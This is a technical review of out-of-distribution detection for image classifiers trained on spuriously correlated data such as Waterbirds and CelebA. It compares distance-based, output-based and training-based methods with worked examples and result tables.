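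## Which detection scores notice the missing label feature

The softmax and energy scores use only the logits. Other scores use the network's *internal features*, the numbers that earlier layers compute from the whole image. These numbers may reflect both the label feature and the environment feature, which are parts of the picture itself. A ResNet-18 computes 512 of these numbers for each image just before its output layer. On Waterbirds, the output layer turns them into two logits. It keeps whatever helps to choose between "waterbird" and "landbird", so it can discard evidence that there is no bird.

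### Distance instead of confidence

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an image's features h are from the nearest class. The detector first computes the average features μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary within a class. The score is

S(x) = −min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less in directions where the training images themselves vary a lot.

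The *Gram matrix* score multiplies the responses of every pair of channels at each layer and compares the products with the range seen in training images of the predicted class. Channels respond to different visual patterns, so an image can stand out for an unusual combination of patterns even if each response is ordinary by itself. The *nearest-neighbour* score uses the distance from an image's features to those of its k-th closest training image.

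Suppose a network has only two internal features. The first averages 3 for waterbirds, −3 for landbirds and 0 when there is no bird. The second averages 3 for water and −3 for land. Images vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. If the classes are equally common and r = 0.9, the average waterbird is at (3, 2.4), because 0.9 · 3 − 0.1 · 3 = 2.4. Within a class, the second feature has a variance of 4.24, compared with 1 for the first, because each class includes both backgrounds. Suppose also that the output layer computes the log-odds for "waterbird" as the first feature plus 0.8 times the second.

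| Image | Internal features | Softmax probability | Distance to nearest class average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (3, 3) | 99.5% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Waterbird on land | (3, −3) | 65% | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Empty lake | (0, 3) | 92% | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| House number | (12, −4) | 99.98% | 11.0 | 9.5 |

The last column gives the square root of the squared distance in the formula. The house number is far from all the training data, yet it has the highest softmax probability of the four, because that probability grows with distance from the class boundary even where there are no training images. The house number is easy to detect with either distance.

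The lake is harder to detect because it is closer to a class average than the waterbird on land is. The common background has pulled that average towards water. The lake is slightly farther away than the bird by Mahalanobis distance, but the gap is small compared with the scatter of individual images, so many lakes would still pass as in-distribution.

### Five scores compared in 2021

Ming and colleagues compared five scores on the same kind of ResNet-18. One of them, ODIN, is a softmax score with a rescaled output and a slightly altered input image. The table gives FPR95 for spurious OOD first, then for conventional OOD.

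| Score | Uses | ColorMNIST, r = 0.45 | Waterbirds, r = 0.7 | CelebA, r ≈ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Outputs | 43.0% / 3.2% | 74.7% / 47.5% | 83.7% / 22.6% |
| ODIN | Outputs | 38.1% / 1.9% | 77.3% / 34.1% | 81.1% / 11.5% |
| Energy | Outputs | 30.5% / 7.7% | 74.2% / 37.4% | 71.3% / 13.9% |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 15.0% / 0.04% | 69.4% / 0.8% | 78.8% / 2.3% |
| Gram matrices | Features | 4.3% / 0.05% | 58.3% / 0.7% | 81.2% / 3.1% |

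On Waterbirds, switching from softmax to the Mahalanobis distance cut FPR95 from 47.5% to 0.8% on conventional OOD images, but only from 74.7% to 69.4% on spurious OOD images. The smaller drop may be chance, since the energy score's FPR95 in the same setting had a standard deviation of 13 points between runs.

Ming and colleagues say that the Mahalanobis score improved detection of spurious OOD images the most, but in their results the Gram score did better on both ColorMNIST and Waterbirds. On CelebA, the energy score had a lower FPR95 than either feature-based score. The AUROCs on CelebA were 83.1% for Mahalanobis, 82.0% for energy and 68.6% for Gram matrices, so using internal features does not guarantee that a score will detect images without hair.

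It is also unclear how much access to OOD images helped the feature-based scores. Zhang and Ranganath point out that the 2021 versions combine features from all layers, which requires OOD images for validation. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examines this kind of fitting. Researchers fit the original 2018 Mahalanobis detector with one weight per layer, using both in-distribution and OOD images, and they fit a separate set of weights for each OOD dataset. If they then test on other images from the same OOD dataset, they can't tell whether the weights detect unfamiliar images in general or just that dataset. The paper's remedy is to fit the weights on some OOD datasets and test on another that was not used for fitting.

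The large gain on conventional images doesn't seem to depend on such help. Zhang and Ranganath used only last-layer features, which requires no OOD images, and their Mahalanobis score still had an AUROC of 98.4% on house numbers for Waterbirds at r = 0.7. But their version did poorly on spurious OOD images at every correlation strength, and on Waterbirds it sometimes did worse than scores computed from the model's outputs.

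### The environment is still in the features

Zhang and Ranganath attribute this to the information in the network's last-layer features. They trained a separate model of 100 decision trees to predict the environment from those features. It distinguished water from land with an AUROC of 0.92 on Waterbirds at r = 0.7, and men from women with an AUROC of 0.85 on CelebA. On the coloured digits it was almost perfect. An image of a lake therefore matches the training images in every feature that reflects the background, and only the remaining features can distinguish it from them.

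Zhang and Ranganath note that a detector that knew the exact distribution of the training features would still detect an image of a lake with no bird, provided some features registered the bird's absence. But real detectors estimate this distribution, and features that don't help add noise. For Gaussian features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary image averages d, the number of features, with a standard deviation of √(2d). Suppose the bird's absence shifts a single feature by three standard deviations, which adds 9 to the squared distance. With 10 features, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 4.5, so the lake image stands out. With 512 features, it is 32, and an increase of 9 is too small to separate the lake image from ordinary bird images. An image of a house number differs in many features at once, so it stands out in both cases.

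Li and colleagues measured a similar problem in ImageNet classifiers in 2025. They divide the errors of feature-based detectors into two main kinds. In the first, OOD images have *indistinguishable* features because training did not require the classifier to learn what sets them apart. For example, a ResNet-18 can classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs. When they trained one on those three classes and tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%. In the second, the difference is present in the features, but *irrelevant* ones obscure it.

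To estimate the first kind of error, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that sees the features of both in-distribution and OOD images. Images it fails to separate count as indistinguishable. To estimate the second, they kept only the combinations of features that worked best for a particular OOD dataset, which raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by over 10 points on average. But the best combinations for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what the OOD images will look like. Results improved slowly with network size. Even with features from the largest network they tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD stayed more than 5 points below 100%.

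Li and colleagues conclude that these methods answer the wrong question, because being far from the training features is not the same as coming from a different distribution. The argument is convincing for dogs and cats, but the claim that "no feature-based method" could do better than the oracle holds only if the best possible rule is linear. In the two-feature example, birdless scenes lie between the waterbirds and the landbirds, so any weighted sum of the two features has an AUROC of 50% on a mix of lakes and forests. A distance-based score can still separate most of these scenes from the bird images. The oracle may therefore underestimate how well feature-based methods can detect spurious OOD images.

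Combining the two families of scores doesn't reliably help either. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis and softmax scores and found gains on some networks and datasets but not others. *CORE* (2026) attributes such inconsistency to scores that mix confidence with class membership. It splits the features into a part along the predicted class's output weights and a part at right angles to them, scores each part, and adds the results. The method still has trouble detecting unknown classes that closely resemble the known ones.

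### Removing the environment's features

If some features mostly describe the environment, one could drop them. Smeu, Burceanu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Novelty Detection through Style-Conscious Feature Ranking*, introduced a method called Stylist that does this for pretrained networks. It needs an environment label for each training image, and works in two steps:

1. For each feature, compare its distribution in every pair of training environments using the Wasserstein distance (the least average movement needed to turn one distribution into the other), and average the results.
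2. Remove the features with the highest averages, and run an ordinary detector such as nearest neighbours on the rest.

Smeu and colleagues tested Stylist on COCOShift, made by pasting objects onto landscapes, much as in Waterbirds. With a correlation of 95% and a ResNet-18, the AUROC of nearest neighbours rose from 79.8% to 85.1% when Stylist discarded 70% of the features. With CLIP's features, it rose only from 94.5% to 94.9%. Both gains are the largest across the different shares of features discarded, so a user who had to pick the share in advance might gain less.

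The test also differs from the empty lake example because its landscapes are new and the detector should accept known objects in front of them, as with the waterbird in a living room. On Waterbirds, the ranking could be less reliable, because at r = 0.9 the birds also differ between environments. In the two-feature example, the background feature moves by 6 between water and land, and the bird feature by 4.8. Stylist would still drop the background feature first, but by a small margin. At r = 1, both features would move by 6 and tie in the ranking.

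*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) scores the parts of an object separately to try to keep the background from affecting the result. It argues that features of a full image often encode the background, which can raise the false positive rate.

### SPROD's three stages

SPROD, by Zohrabi and colleagues, keeps all the features and corrects the class averages instead. It needs class labels but no environment labels. SPROD first rescales every feature vector to length one, but the example below omits this step. Suppose the two-feature example has 1,000 waterbirds, 900 on water and 100 on land, and 1,000 landbirds, 900 on land and 100 on water.

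1. *Class averages.* SPROD averages the features of each class, which gives (3, 2.4) for waterbirds and (−3, −2.4) for landbirds.
2. *Splitting by misclassification.* It assigns every training image to the nearer average. About 32 of the waterbirds on land end up closer to the landbirds, while almost none of the waterbirds on water do. SPROD gives the misclassified waterbirds an average of their own, at about (2.1, −3.7). The average of the others moves to (3.0, 2.6).
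3. *Reassignment.* The other 68 waterbirds on land are still in the wrong group. SPROD now moves each waterbird to the closer of the two waterbird averages, so nearly all 100 come together, and then recomputes the averages. They end up close to (3, 3) and (3, −3), the true centres of the two groups.

The detection score is the negative distance to the nearest of all these averages. The waterbird on land was 5.4 from its class average and is now at the centre of its own group, while the lake is still 3 from the nearest average. A threshold can therefore accept the bird and reject most lakes.

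With more than two classes, stage 2 groups each class's misclassified images by the class they were mistaken for. SPROD assumes that these images were misclassified because they share an environment with the other class. If they instead have the wrong label, as some images in both Waterbirds and CelebA do, SPROD could create an average of mislabeled images.

Zohrabi and colleagues also tested the stages separately on Waterbirds. Plain class averages were competitive at r = 0.5. At r = 0.9, all three versions got worse, but the full method lost much less than the other two, as expected if the correlation pulls the averages off centre.

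### Results with an unchanged ResNet-50

In 2025, Zohrabi and colleagues compared SPROD with eleven other scores, using a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The table shows results for six of the twelve scores on Waterbirds and CelebA at r = 0.9. ViM combines features and logits.

| Detector | Waterbirds, AUROC | Waterbirds, FPR95 | CelebA, AUROC | CelebA, FPR95 | UrbanCars, AUROC | Spurious ImageNet, AUROC |
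|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 62.3% | 87.9% | 46.0% | 98.7% | 38.5% | 83.1% |
| Energy | 62.0% | 89.2% | 45.4% | 98.6% | 38.4% | 80.6% |
| ViM | 79.6% | 61.4% | 50.4% | 96.2% | 60.7% | 77.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 90.2% | 49.2% | 57.8% | 96.0% | 91.8% | 58.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.6% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 94.4% | 91.1% | 77.4% |
| SPROD | 98.8% | 4.7% | 61.6% | 93.7% | 97.4% | 85.3% |

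On Waterbirds, nearest neighbours did as well as SPROD without correcting for the correlation. This makes sense because the score compares an image with individual training images. The r = 0.9 training set includes 369 waterbirds on land, so a new image of a waterbird on land has plenty of similar images to match, even though they are a small share of the class. SPROD's advantage is clearer on UrbanCars, where the rarest groups have only 10 images each.

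On CelebA, even SPROD accepted about 94% of the bald men at the threshold that keeps 95% of the other faces. With the same network, it had an AUROC of 100% when separating CelebA faces from conventional OOD images, such as pictures of house numbers.

Part of the order reversed on Spurious ImageNet, where the Mahalanobis score fell behind softmax. SPROD's lead in AUROC over GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, was only 0.1 points there, and three of the eleven other detectors had a lower FPR95 than SPROD's 58.0%, so the paper's statement that SPROD was superior in all experiments is too strong. Zohrabi and colleagues suggest that Mahalanobis may overfit because it has to estimate a full covariance matrix. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that detection steadily improved as they gradually replaced the estimated covariance of a ResNet-50's ImageNet features with the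 identity matrix, which weights all directions equally, even though the resulting model described the training data less well.

The softmax formula itself accounts for some of the poor detection. Zohrabi and colleagues kept SPROD's features and averages but converted the distances into softmax probabilities, and detection got substantially worse, particularly on the datasets with two classes. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the two distances. A bird at distances of 1 and 2 from the two classes and a lake at distances of 10 and 11 both get a probability of 73% for the nearer class. The loss was smaller with more classes, which is consistent with output-based scores doing better on Spurious ImageNet. *PROTON* (2026), a detector for medical models that match images with text, adds a distance to its softmax score for much the same reason.

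### Training on the task can make detection worse

Zohrabi and colleagues compared ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks before and after *fine-tuning*, which means continuing to train a pretrained network on a new task, in this case Waterbirds. The fine-tuned networks were generally worse at detecting scenes with no bird, even though they had been trained on birds. Detection worsened most with feature-based scores.

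The correlation can't be the only reason, because fine-tuning tended to hurt at r = 0.5 as well as at r = 0.9. A more general explanation follows from Li and colleagues' argument. ImageNet's thousand classes include dozens of kinds of bird, as well as "lakeside" and "seashore", so a network pretrained on them must learn to distinguish a bird from an empty shore. Fine-tuning on Waterbirds only trains the network to tell two groups of birds apart, so it can lose the distinction that detection needs.

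This would also explain why the unchanged ResNet-50 did so well on Waterbirds and so badly on CelebA. ImageNet's classes don't sort people by how much hair they have, so representing hair would have done little to help the network during pretraining. The 98.8% on Waterbirds may therefore be due as much to what ImageNet contains as to SPROD. Zohrabi and colleagues also tested SPROD with ten networks. Averaged over all five datasets, its AUROC ranged from 83.0% with a ResNet-18 to 90.1% with Swin-B, a larger and more recent network. That 7.1-point spread is wider than SPROD's 4.7-point lead over nearest neighbours with the ResNet-50.

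### Vision-language detectors

CLIP, the model pretrained to match images with captions, allows detection with no training images at all. In 2022, Ming and colleagues proposed *maximum concept matching* (MCM), which works as follows:

1. Put each class name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a waterbird", and convert it into a vector with CLIP's text encoder.
2. Convert the test image into a vector with the image encoder, and compute its cosine similarity sᵢ to each sentence.
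3. Apply a softmax with temperature τ, and use the largest value as the detection score:

S(x) = max over i of exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The softmax has a different role here than in an ordinary classifier because CLIP's similarities mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, and an OOD image tends to have nearly the same similarity to every class name. An in-distribution image fits one name better than the rest, and the softmax measures this difference. With 100 ImageNet classes and photographs of plants as the OOD images, adding the softmax at τ = 1 lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points compared with using the largest similarity alone.

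On the spurious OOD images for Waterbirds, Ming and colleagues reported these results in 2022:

| Detector, all using CLIP | What it takes from the Waterbirds training set | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of a trained classifier | A classification layer | 91.0% | 39.6% |
| MCM | Nothing | 98.4% | 5.9% |
| Mahalanobis on image features | Class averages and covariance | 99.6% | 2.2% |

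Ming and colleagues blame the first result on exposure to the correlated training set. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Mahalanobis score used the same kind of training data and did best of all. They describe their softmax baseline as a linear layer trained on CLIP's unchanged image features, so the information needed to reject the lakes was presumably still in the features but lost in the classification layer. The Mahalanobis score did poorly, however, when they used ten ImageNet classes as in-distribution and similar ones as OOD, such as dogs and wolves. Its FPR95 was 78.3%, compared with 5.0% for MCM.

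MCM's 98% is also uncertain. Zohrabi and colleagues collected results from other papers that ran MCM on Waterbirds with the same version of CLIP. The AUROC was 90.3% in one and 93.3% in another, and the FPR95 ranges from 5.9% in the original paper to 25.7%. Differences in prompt wording or scene selection might explain the variation. Later vision-language detectors reach up to 99.0%, and SPROD matches that using only CLIP's image features.

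### Does a zero-shot result test a learned correlation?

With MCM, a system built on CLIP would usually reject an empty lake. This result doesn't show that the method would still work if its training data contained a spurious correlation, because the experiment didn't include one. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) makes a related point about newer models that answer questions about images. Waterbirds and CelebA are useful for testing what a model learns from skewed training data, but models that aren't fine-tuned for the task need other tests.

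CLIP may still have learned spurious correlations, since the pretraining images whose captions mention waterbirds presumably show water most often. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) improved the worst-group accuracy of zero-shot models on Waterbirds by roughly 4 to 14 points over the best earlier correction.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, also found that the background affects confidence. They let two CLIP models and a similar model, SigLIP, decline to answer when the margin between the two class scores was small. With the threshold set so that the models answered about 80% of the Waterbirds test images, the share they answered was 13 to 22 percentage points lower in the worst-served group than overall. Putting the same bird on a different background changed the margin. Using the largest class score instead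 of the margin reduced the gap to between 4 and 6 points, but the models made slightly more errors on the images they answered.

With two classes, the softmax probability depends only on this margin, so an MCM detector that uses only the names "waterbird" and "landbird" would also be sensitive to the background. It could still reject most lakes if their margins were smaller than those of nearly all birds, as the 98% suggests. But any remaining errors would come from a correlation in CLIP's pretraining data that nobody has measured or controlled.

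Zohrabi and colleagues came closer to testing a learned correlation by fitting a detector, SPROD, to CLIP's features at different values of r, using only a few training images per group. With four images in each rare group, detection was better at r = 0.5 than at r = 0.9, but both results were already close to those with the full training set. CLIP's features evidently separate birds from empty scenery so well that a skewed sample of birds does little harm to detection.

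## Whether training against the correlation improves detection

One way to improve detection is to use a better detection score, which works with any classifier. Another is to train a classifier that relies less on the environment, and the obvious candidates are the methods that raise worst-group accuracy. The evidence that these methods improve detection is mixed. They might help because a network that recognizes waterbirds on land must be using the bird, so it might be less confident about a lake with no bird.

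### Five training objectives tested in 2021

Ming and colleagues trained networks with five objectives from research on generalization. All five use environment labels as well as class labels.

- *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM) looks for features on which the same output layer is the best one in every environment. The practical version adds a penalty whenever rescaling the outputs would lower the loss in some environment.
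- *Group DRO* minimizes the loss of the worst group.
- *Risk extrapolation* (REx) penalizes differences in loss between environments.
- *Domain-adversarial training* (DANN) adjusts the features until a second network can't predict the environment from them.
- *Conditional domain-adversarial training* (CDANN) does the same within each class.

The table shows how well the energy score then detected spurious OOD images.

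| Training | Waterbirds (r = 0.7), FPR95 | Waterbirds, AUROC | CelebA (r ≈ 0.8), FPR95 | CelebA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.2% | 81.0% | 71.3% | 82.0% |
| IRM | 72.4% | 81.3% | 70.1% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | 70.8% | 82.9% | 68.8% | 83.4% |
| REx | 73.8% | 81.3% | 72.4% | 81.9% |
| DANN | 72.8% | 81.1% | 70.0% | 82.3% |
| CDANN | 72.4% | 82.1% | 69.9% | 82.9% |

Group DRO did best on both datasets, but it beat ERM by only about two points of AUROC on Waterbirds and one on CelebA. Ming and colleagues conclude that spurious OOD images remain hard to detect even with these training objectives.

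However, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of five points in AUROC. On Waterbirds, the AUROCs of ERM and group DRO each had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points over four runs, so the standard error of their difference is about 3 points.

It is also unclear whether these networks would have done better on the group test. Ming and colleagues report 96.6% in-distribution accuracy on Waterbirds for both ERM and group DRO, but they don't break it down by group. In Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 experiments, group DRO worked best with early stopping or a weight penalty of at least 0.1. Ming and colleagues trained for 30 epochs and tried penalties only up to 0.05. Their result therefore provides little evidence about networks known to do well on every group.

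### Environments defined by background alone

Zhang and Ranganath gave a different explanation in 2023. Ming and colleagues took most of their training code from a software library that requires every class to be present in every environment, so they used all the images with water as one environment and all the images with land as the other. Zhang and Ranganath argue that with these environments, the objectives don't force a network to stop using the background.

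For example, suppose the classes are equally common, r = 0.9, and both kinds of bird are equally easy to recognize. A network computes the log-odds of "waterbird" from the bird, then adds 2.2 if the background is water and subtracts 2.2 if it is land. Nine out of ten birds on water are waterbirds, and 2.2 is the logarithm of 9, so the adjustment is exactly right within the water images, and likewise within the land images. Rescaling the outputs would not lower the loss in either environment, so IRM adds no penalty. The two environments have equal losses, so REx adds no penalty either, and group DRO has no worse environment to upweight. The network therefore satisfies all three objectives while using the background as much as an ERM network does.

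The two papers differ on how the groups for group DRO were defined. Ming and colleagues define them by label and background together, which would put waterbirds on land in a group of their own. Zhang and Ranganath say the library's code defines groups by background only. The 2021 paper says that "most" of its objectives came from that library, which leaves it unclear whether group DRO did.

Zhang and Ranganath add that group DRO might not be enough even with the right groups. Only the worst group's loss counts, so once that loss stops improving, training doesn't push the network to become more confident about the other groups. A detector that uses the network's outputs needs high scores for all the bird images so that the threshold can be high. This is plausible, but they didn't train a group DRO network to check it.

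### Reweighting the training images

Their own method gives each training image a weight that depends on its label y and environment z:

w(y, z) = P(y) / P(y | z)

The numerator is the share of all training images with that label, and the denominator is the share within that environment. With equally common classes and r = 0.9, half of all birds are waterbirds, but 90% of the birds on water are. The weights are

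- waterbird on water: 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56
- waterbird on land: 0.5 / 0.1 = 5

A waterbird on land therefore counts nine times as much as one on water. Out of 1,000 waterbirds, the 900 on water have a total weight of 500, and so do the 100 on land. In the weighted data, the background carries no information about the label. At r = 0.7, the weights are 0.71 and 1.67, a ratio of only 2.3. At r = 1, there are no waterbirds on land to reweight, so the method can't work.

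These weights stay fixed throughout training, unlike those in group DRO. Zhang and Ranganath also apply them to the validation loss when choosing a model, so they don't need a balanced validation set. For Waterbirds, where landbirds are more common, they also adjust the weights to balance the classes.

The method has a theoretical guarantee of generalization to every distribution that differs from the training data only in how often each label appears with each environment. These distributions contain only pictures of birds, so the guarantee doesn't extend to detecting images such as an empty lake. The argument for detection is less formal. A network whose output depends mostly on the background would do badly on the weighted data, so training should avoid that solution.

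On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, reweighting raised the AUROC of the energy score on spurious OOD images from 82.1% to 86.9%. The standard errors over four runs were about 1.6 points each, so the gain is just over two standard errors of the difference. Zhang and Ranganath call it statistically significant, though with so few runs it is borderline. Stronger evidence is that reweighting helped each time they generated Waterbirds again with three more random seeds. It also helped on CelebA and the coloured digits with every score computed from the outputs, except the energy score on the digits.

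These results don't show that reweighting is better than group DRO. Zhang and Ranganath compare their 86.9% with the 82.9% published by Ming and colleagues, who used a different version of the dataset. The difference is also less than 1.5 standard errors.

A simpler way to balance the data is to discard images from the common groups. On Waterbirds at r = 0.9, this gave about the same detection performance with the softmax score as reweighting did, but accuracy was lower, presumably because the network had fewer training images.

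### Does accuracy rise with detection?

Zhang and Ranganath conclude that networks more robust to the correlation are also better at output-based detection. They measure robustness by accuracy on a test set in which the environment doesn't predict the label:

| Training set | ERM | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, r = 0.7 | 69.7% | 73.9% |
| Coloured digits, r = 0.9 | 48.9% | 75.9% |
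| Waterbirds, r = 0.7 | 93.1% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, r = 0.9 | 89.4% | 90.9% |
| CelebA, r = 0.7 | 89.1% | 90.2% |
| CelebA, r = 0.9 | 84.7% | 89.0% |

Accuracy rose in five of the six rows, and detection generally improved too. In the remaining row, Waterbirds at r = 0.7, accuracy stayed the same but the energy score's AUROC still rose by almost five points.

Gains in some groups and losses in others could have cancelled out in this average, but the paper doesn't report worst-group accuracy.

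The table also compares only two training methods, so it is evidence only that one particular change tends to improve both accuracy and detection. Testing whether group accuracy predicts detection across many methods would require measuring both on each of a large set of networks, and neither the 2021 paper nor the 2023 paper includes those measurements.

### Removing the environment from the features

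Reweighting discourages the output layer from using the background, but the background remains in the network's internal features. Zhang and Ranganath's decision trees still distinguished water from land with an AUROC of 0.92 after reweighting, the same as after ERM. The Mahalanobis score measures distance in those features, so reweighting alone may not improve it.

For detectors of this kind they add a penalty. If r(x) stands for the features of image x, the training loss becomes

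reweighted loss + λ · I(z; r(x), y)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and I is the *mutual information* between the environment and the features and label taken together. To estimate it, they train a second network, the critic, to guess the environment from the features and the label:

I = average of log[P(z | r(x), y) / P(z)]

If both backgrounds are equally common and the critic gives the right one a probability of 90%, the penalty is log(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59. If the critic can do no better than 50%, the penalty is zero. Because the features keep changing, the critic is trained for two epochs between every two steps of the main network, which takes a lot of compute.

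The average has to be over the reweighted data. In the original data at r = 0.9, a feature that perfectly separates waterbirds from landbirds also predicts the background correctly 90% of the time, so a penalty on predicting the background would push the network to discard that feature. DANN has this problem when the environments are backgrounds. After reweighting, the same feature predicts the background correctly only 50% of the time, so the penalty no longer discourages the network from using it.

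The penalty should also include the label, because a critic that doesn't receive the label can miss information about the environment in the features. Zhang and Ranganath give an example in which the label feature y and the environment feature z are both numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network's only internal feature is y + z, minus 1 if the sum exceeds 1. This feature alone gives no information about z, because it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever z is. But if OOD images have a familiar z and a y between −1 and 0, half of them get a feature value between 0 and 1, the same range as the in-distribution images, so perfect detection is impossible with this feature. A critic that also receives y can compute z exactly, so the joint penalty rules this feature out. Using y alone as the feature incurs no penalty and separates the two sets perfectly.

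With the penalty, the decision trees' AUROC for the environment fell to 0.74 on Waterbirds and 0.67 on CelebA at r = 0.7, so some information about the environment remained. Detection of spurious OOD images with the Mahalanobis score generally improved on these two datasets, although the CelebA results at r = 0.9 varied too much between runs to be clear.

The penalty also does damage. These AUROCs are for networks trained on Waterbirds at r = 0.9, with house numbers as conventional OOD images:

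| Training | Softmax score | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 91.5% | 99.0% |
| Reweighting | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| Reweighting and penalty | 69.8% | 100.0% |

With the softmax score, detection is worse after training with the penalty than after ordinary training. Zhang and Ranganath attribute this to difficulties in optimization. On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, the penalty also lowered balanced accuracy by about four points.

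On the coloured digits, the penalty hurt even the Mahalanobis score. At r = 0.7, its AUROC on blue digits fell from 99.5% to 65.0%, with large differences between runs. In this dataset the digit doesn't always match the label, so each class contains both zeros and ones. If the features describe only the digit, each class forms two clusters, and its average falls in the empty space between them. The Mahalanobis score is then highest in a region with no training images.

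Zhang and Ranganath prove that CDANN's exact constraint leads to the same classifier as joint independence, and they use this to explain why CDANN did little for output-based detection. By their reasoning, CDANN might still help a feature-based score, but Ming and colleagues tested it only with the energy score.

### When nobody has labelled the environment

Both the weights and the penalty require knowing each image's environment. Zhang and Ranganath tried using the image's outer border as a stand-in for the Waterbirds background label, since the bird is usually near the centre. They first trained a network to predict the bird label from the border alone, then used its output in place of P(y | z) in the formula. If the network gives "waterbird" a 95% probability and the image shows one, the image's weight is 0.5 / 0.95 = 0.53. If the image shows a landbird, its weight is 0.5 / 0.05 = 10.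 Accuracy and detection were comparable to those with exact labels.

Overconfident border predictions would give some images very large weights, so this network has to be well calibrated. The method also depends on the layout of the picture, and a border would be much less useful in CelebA, where gender is visible in the same face as the hair.

Someone also had to decide in advance that the background was the spurious feature. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) describes this as a paradox, since identifying spurious correlations requires knowing the environments, and choosing good environments requires knowing which correlations are spurious. Its method learns the environments during training. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) shows how much depends on the choice by also testing Waterbirds in reverse, with the background as the label and the bird as the spurious feature, so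 that an image of an empty lake has a correct label.

Other recent methods break the correlation by editing the images. *Invariance Pair Guidance* trains on pairs that show the same bird on two backgrounds, which makes it usable at r = 1. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses an image generator to create four new backgrounds around the subject of each training image. Both evaluate their networks by worst-group accuracy. They may well improve detection in the same way as reweighting, but every edited image still contains a bird, so the network is never trained on how to respond to images without one.

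### Training on images with the label feature destroyed

Outlier synthesis supplies such images. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, the version of Regmi's 2024 work published at the CVPR conference in 2026, introduces a method called ASCOOD. It needs no environment labels and no outside photographs. For each training image x, ASCOOD

1. computes the gradient G of the correct class's logit with respect to every pixel, which measures how strongly each pixel affects that logit;
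2. keeps the largest values (the top 10% for Waterbirds) and sets the rest to zero;
3. adds a large multiple of the result to the image, x′ = x + α · G, which should wreck the bird and leave most of the background intact;
4. trains the network to classify x correctly and to give every class the same probability on x′.

Adding the gradient rather than subtracting it makes the outliers harder to detect, because a small step in this direction raises the correct class's logit. The network therefore tends to stay confident as the bird disappears, and training then has to correct that confidence.

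The loss for the fourth step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's predicted probabilities from equal probabilities. With two classes, the loss is 0.60 if the network gives a ruined waterbird a 98% probability of being a waterbird, and zero if it gives 50%.

The two aims can get out of balance. If the network is 99% sure about both the real bird and the ruined one, the loss gradient on the logit has a magnitude of only 0.01 for the real bird but 0.49 for the ruined one. ASCOOD limits this imbalance by standardizing each image's features, which caps their overall size and makes extreme confidence harder to reach.

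Early in training, the gradient does not reliably show where the bird is. On Waterbirds, α therefore starts at 300, which is large enough to ruin the image even when the gradient is wrong, and falls to 30 as the gradient becomes more reliable. This schedule gave an FPR95 of 11.4%, compared with 17.3% for a constant α of 30 and 35.7% for a constant α of 10, which presumably leaves too much of the bird intact.

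The test sets follow Ming and colleagues, with r ≈ 0.9 for Waterbirds and r ≈ 0.8 for CelebA. The network is a ResNet-18. *Outlier exposure*, an older method, trains the network to make uncertain predictions on outside photographs, which were pictures of cars in the Waterbirds experiment. NPOS creates artificial outliers among the network's internal features.

| Method | Waterbirds, FPR95 | Waterbirds, AUROC | CelebA, FPR95 | CelebA, AUROC |
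|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, softmax score | 60.4% | 77.2% | 56.0% | 82.5% |
| NPOS | 42.9% | 89.0% | 54.4% | 82.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 33.3% | 92.6% | 100.0% | 70.2% |
| ASCOOD, softmax score | 24.1% | 90.8% | 49.6% | 83.3% |
| ASCOOD, ODIN score | 11.4% | 97.5% | 42.6% | 86.5% |

The ODIN row gives the paper's main results, the best of more than 30 methods on both datasets. Part of the gain over ERM comes from the change of score, since ODIN's settings were tuned on a validation set of OOD images. When both networks use the softmax score, the improvement on Waterbirds is still large. On CelebA, FPR95 falls by 6.4 points, but AUROC rises by only 0.8, which is within the variation between runs.

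The effectiveness of outlier exposure depends on the choice of outliers. On CelebA, the network wrongly accepted only 0.04% of conventional OOD images as in-distribution, but it accepted every image of a bald man. It had probably learned to give low-confidence predictions for images without a face, which doesn't help detect bald men because their images contain faces.

### What the network learns from ruined images

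The explanation for ASCOOD is that it destroys the label feature and keeps the environment. The paper's supplement compares several ways of corrupting the Waterbirds images, and some of the results don't fit this explanation well.

| How the training outliers are made | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Add the gradient to the top 10% of pixels | 11.4% | 97.5% |
| Add the gradient to all pixels | 13.9% | 97.1% |
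| Shuffle the 5% of pixels with the most influence | 13.2% | 97.4% |
| Shuffle a random 5% of pixels | 19.5% | 96.5% |
| Add random noise everywhere, best FPR95 | 36.5% | 89.9% |
| Shuffle all pixels | 45.2% | 89.3% |

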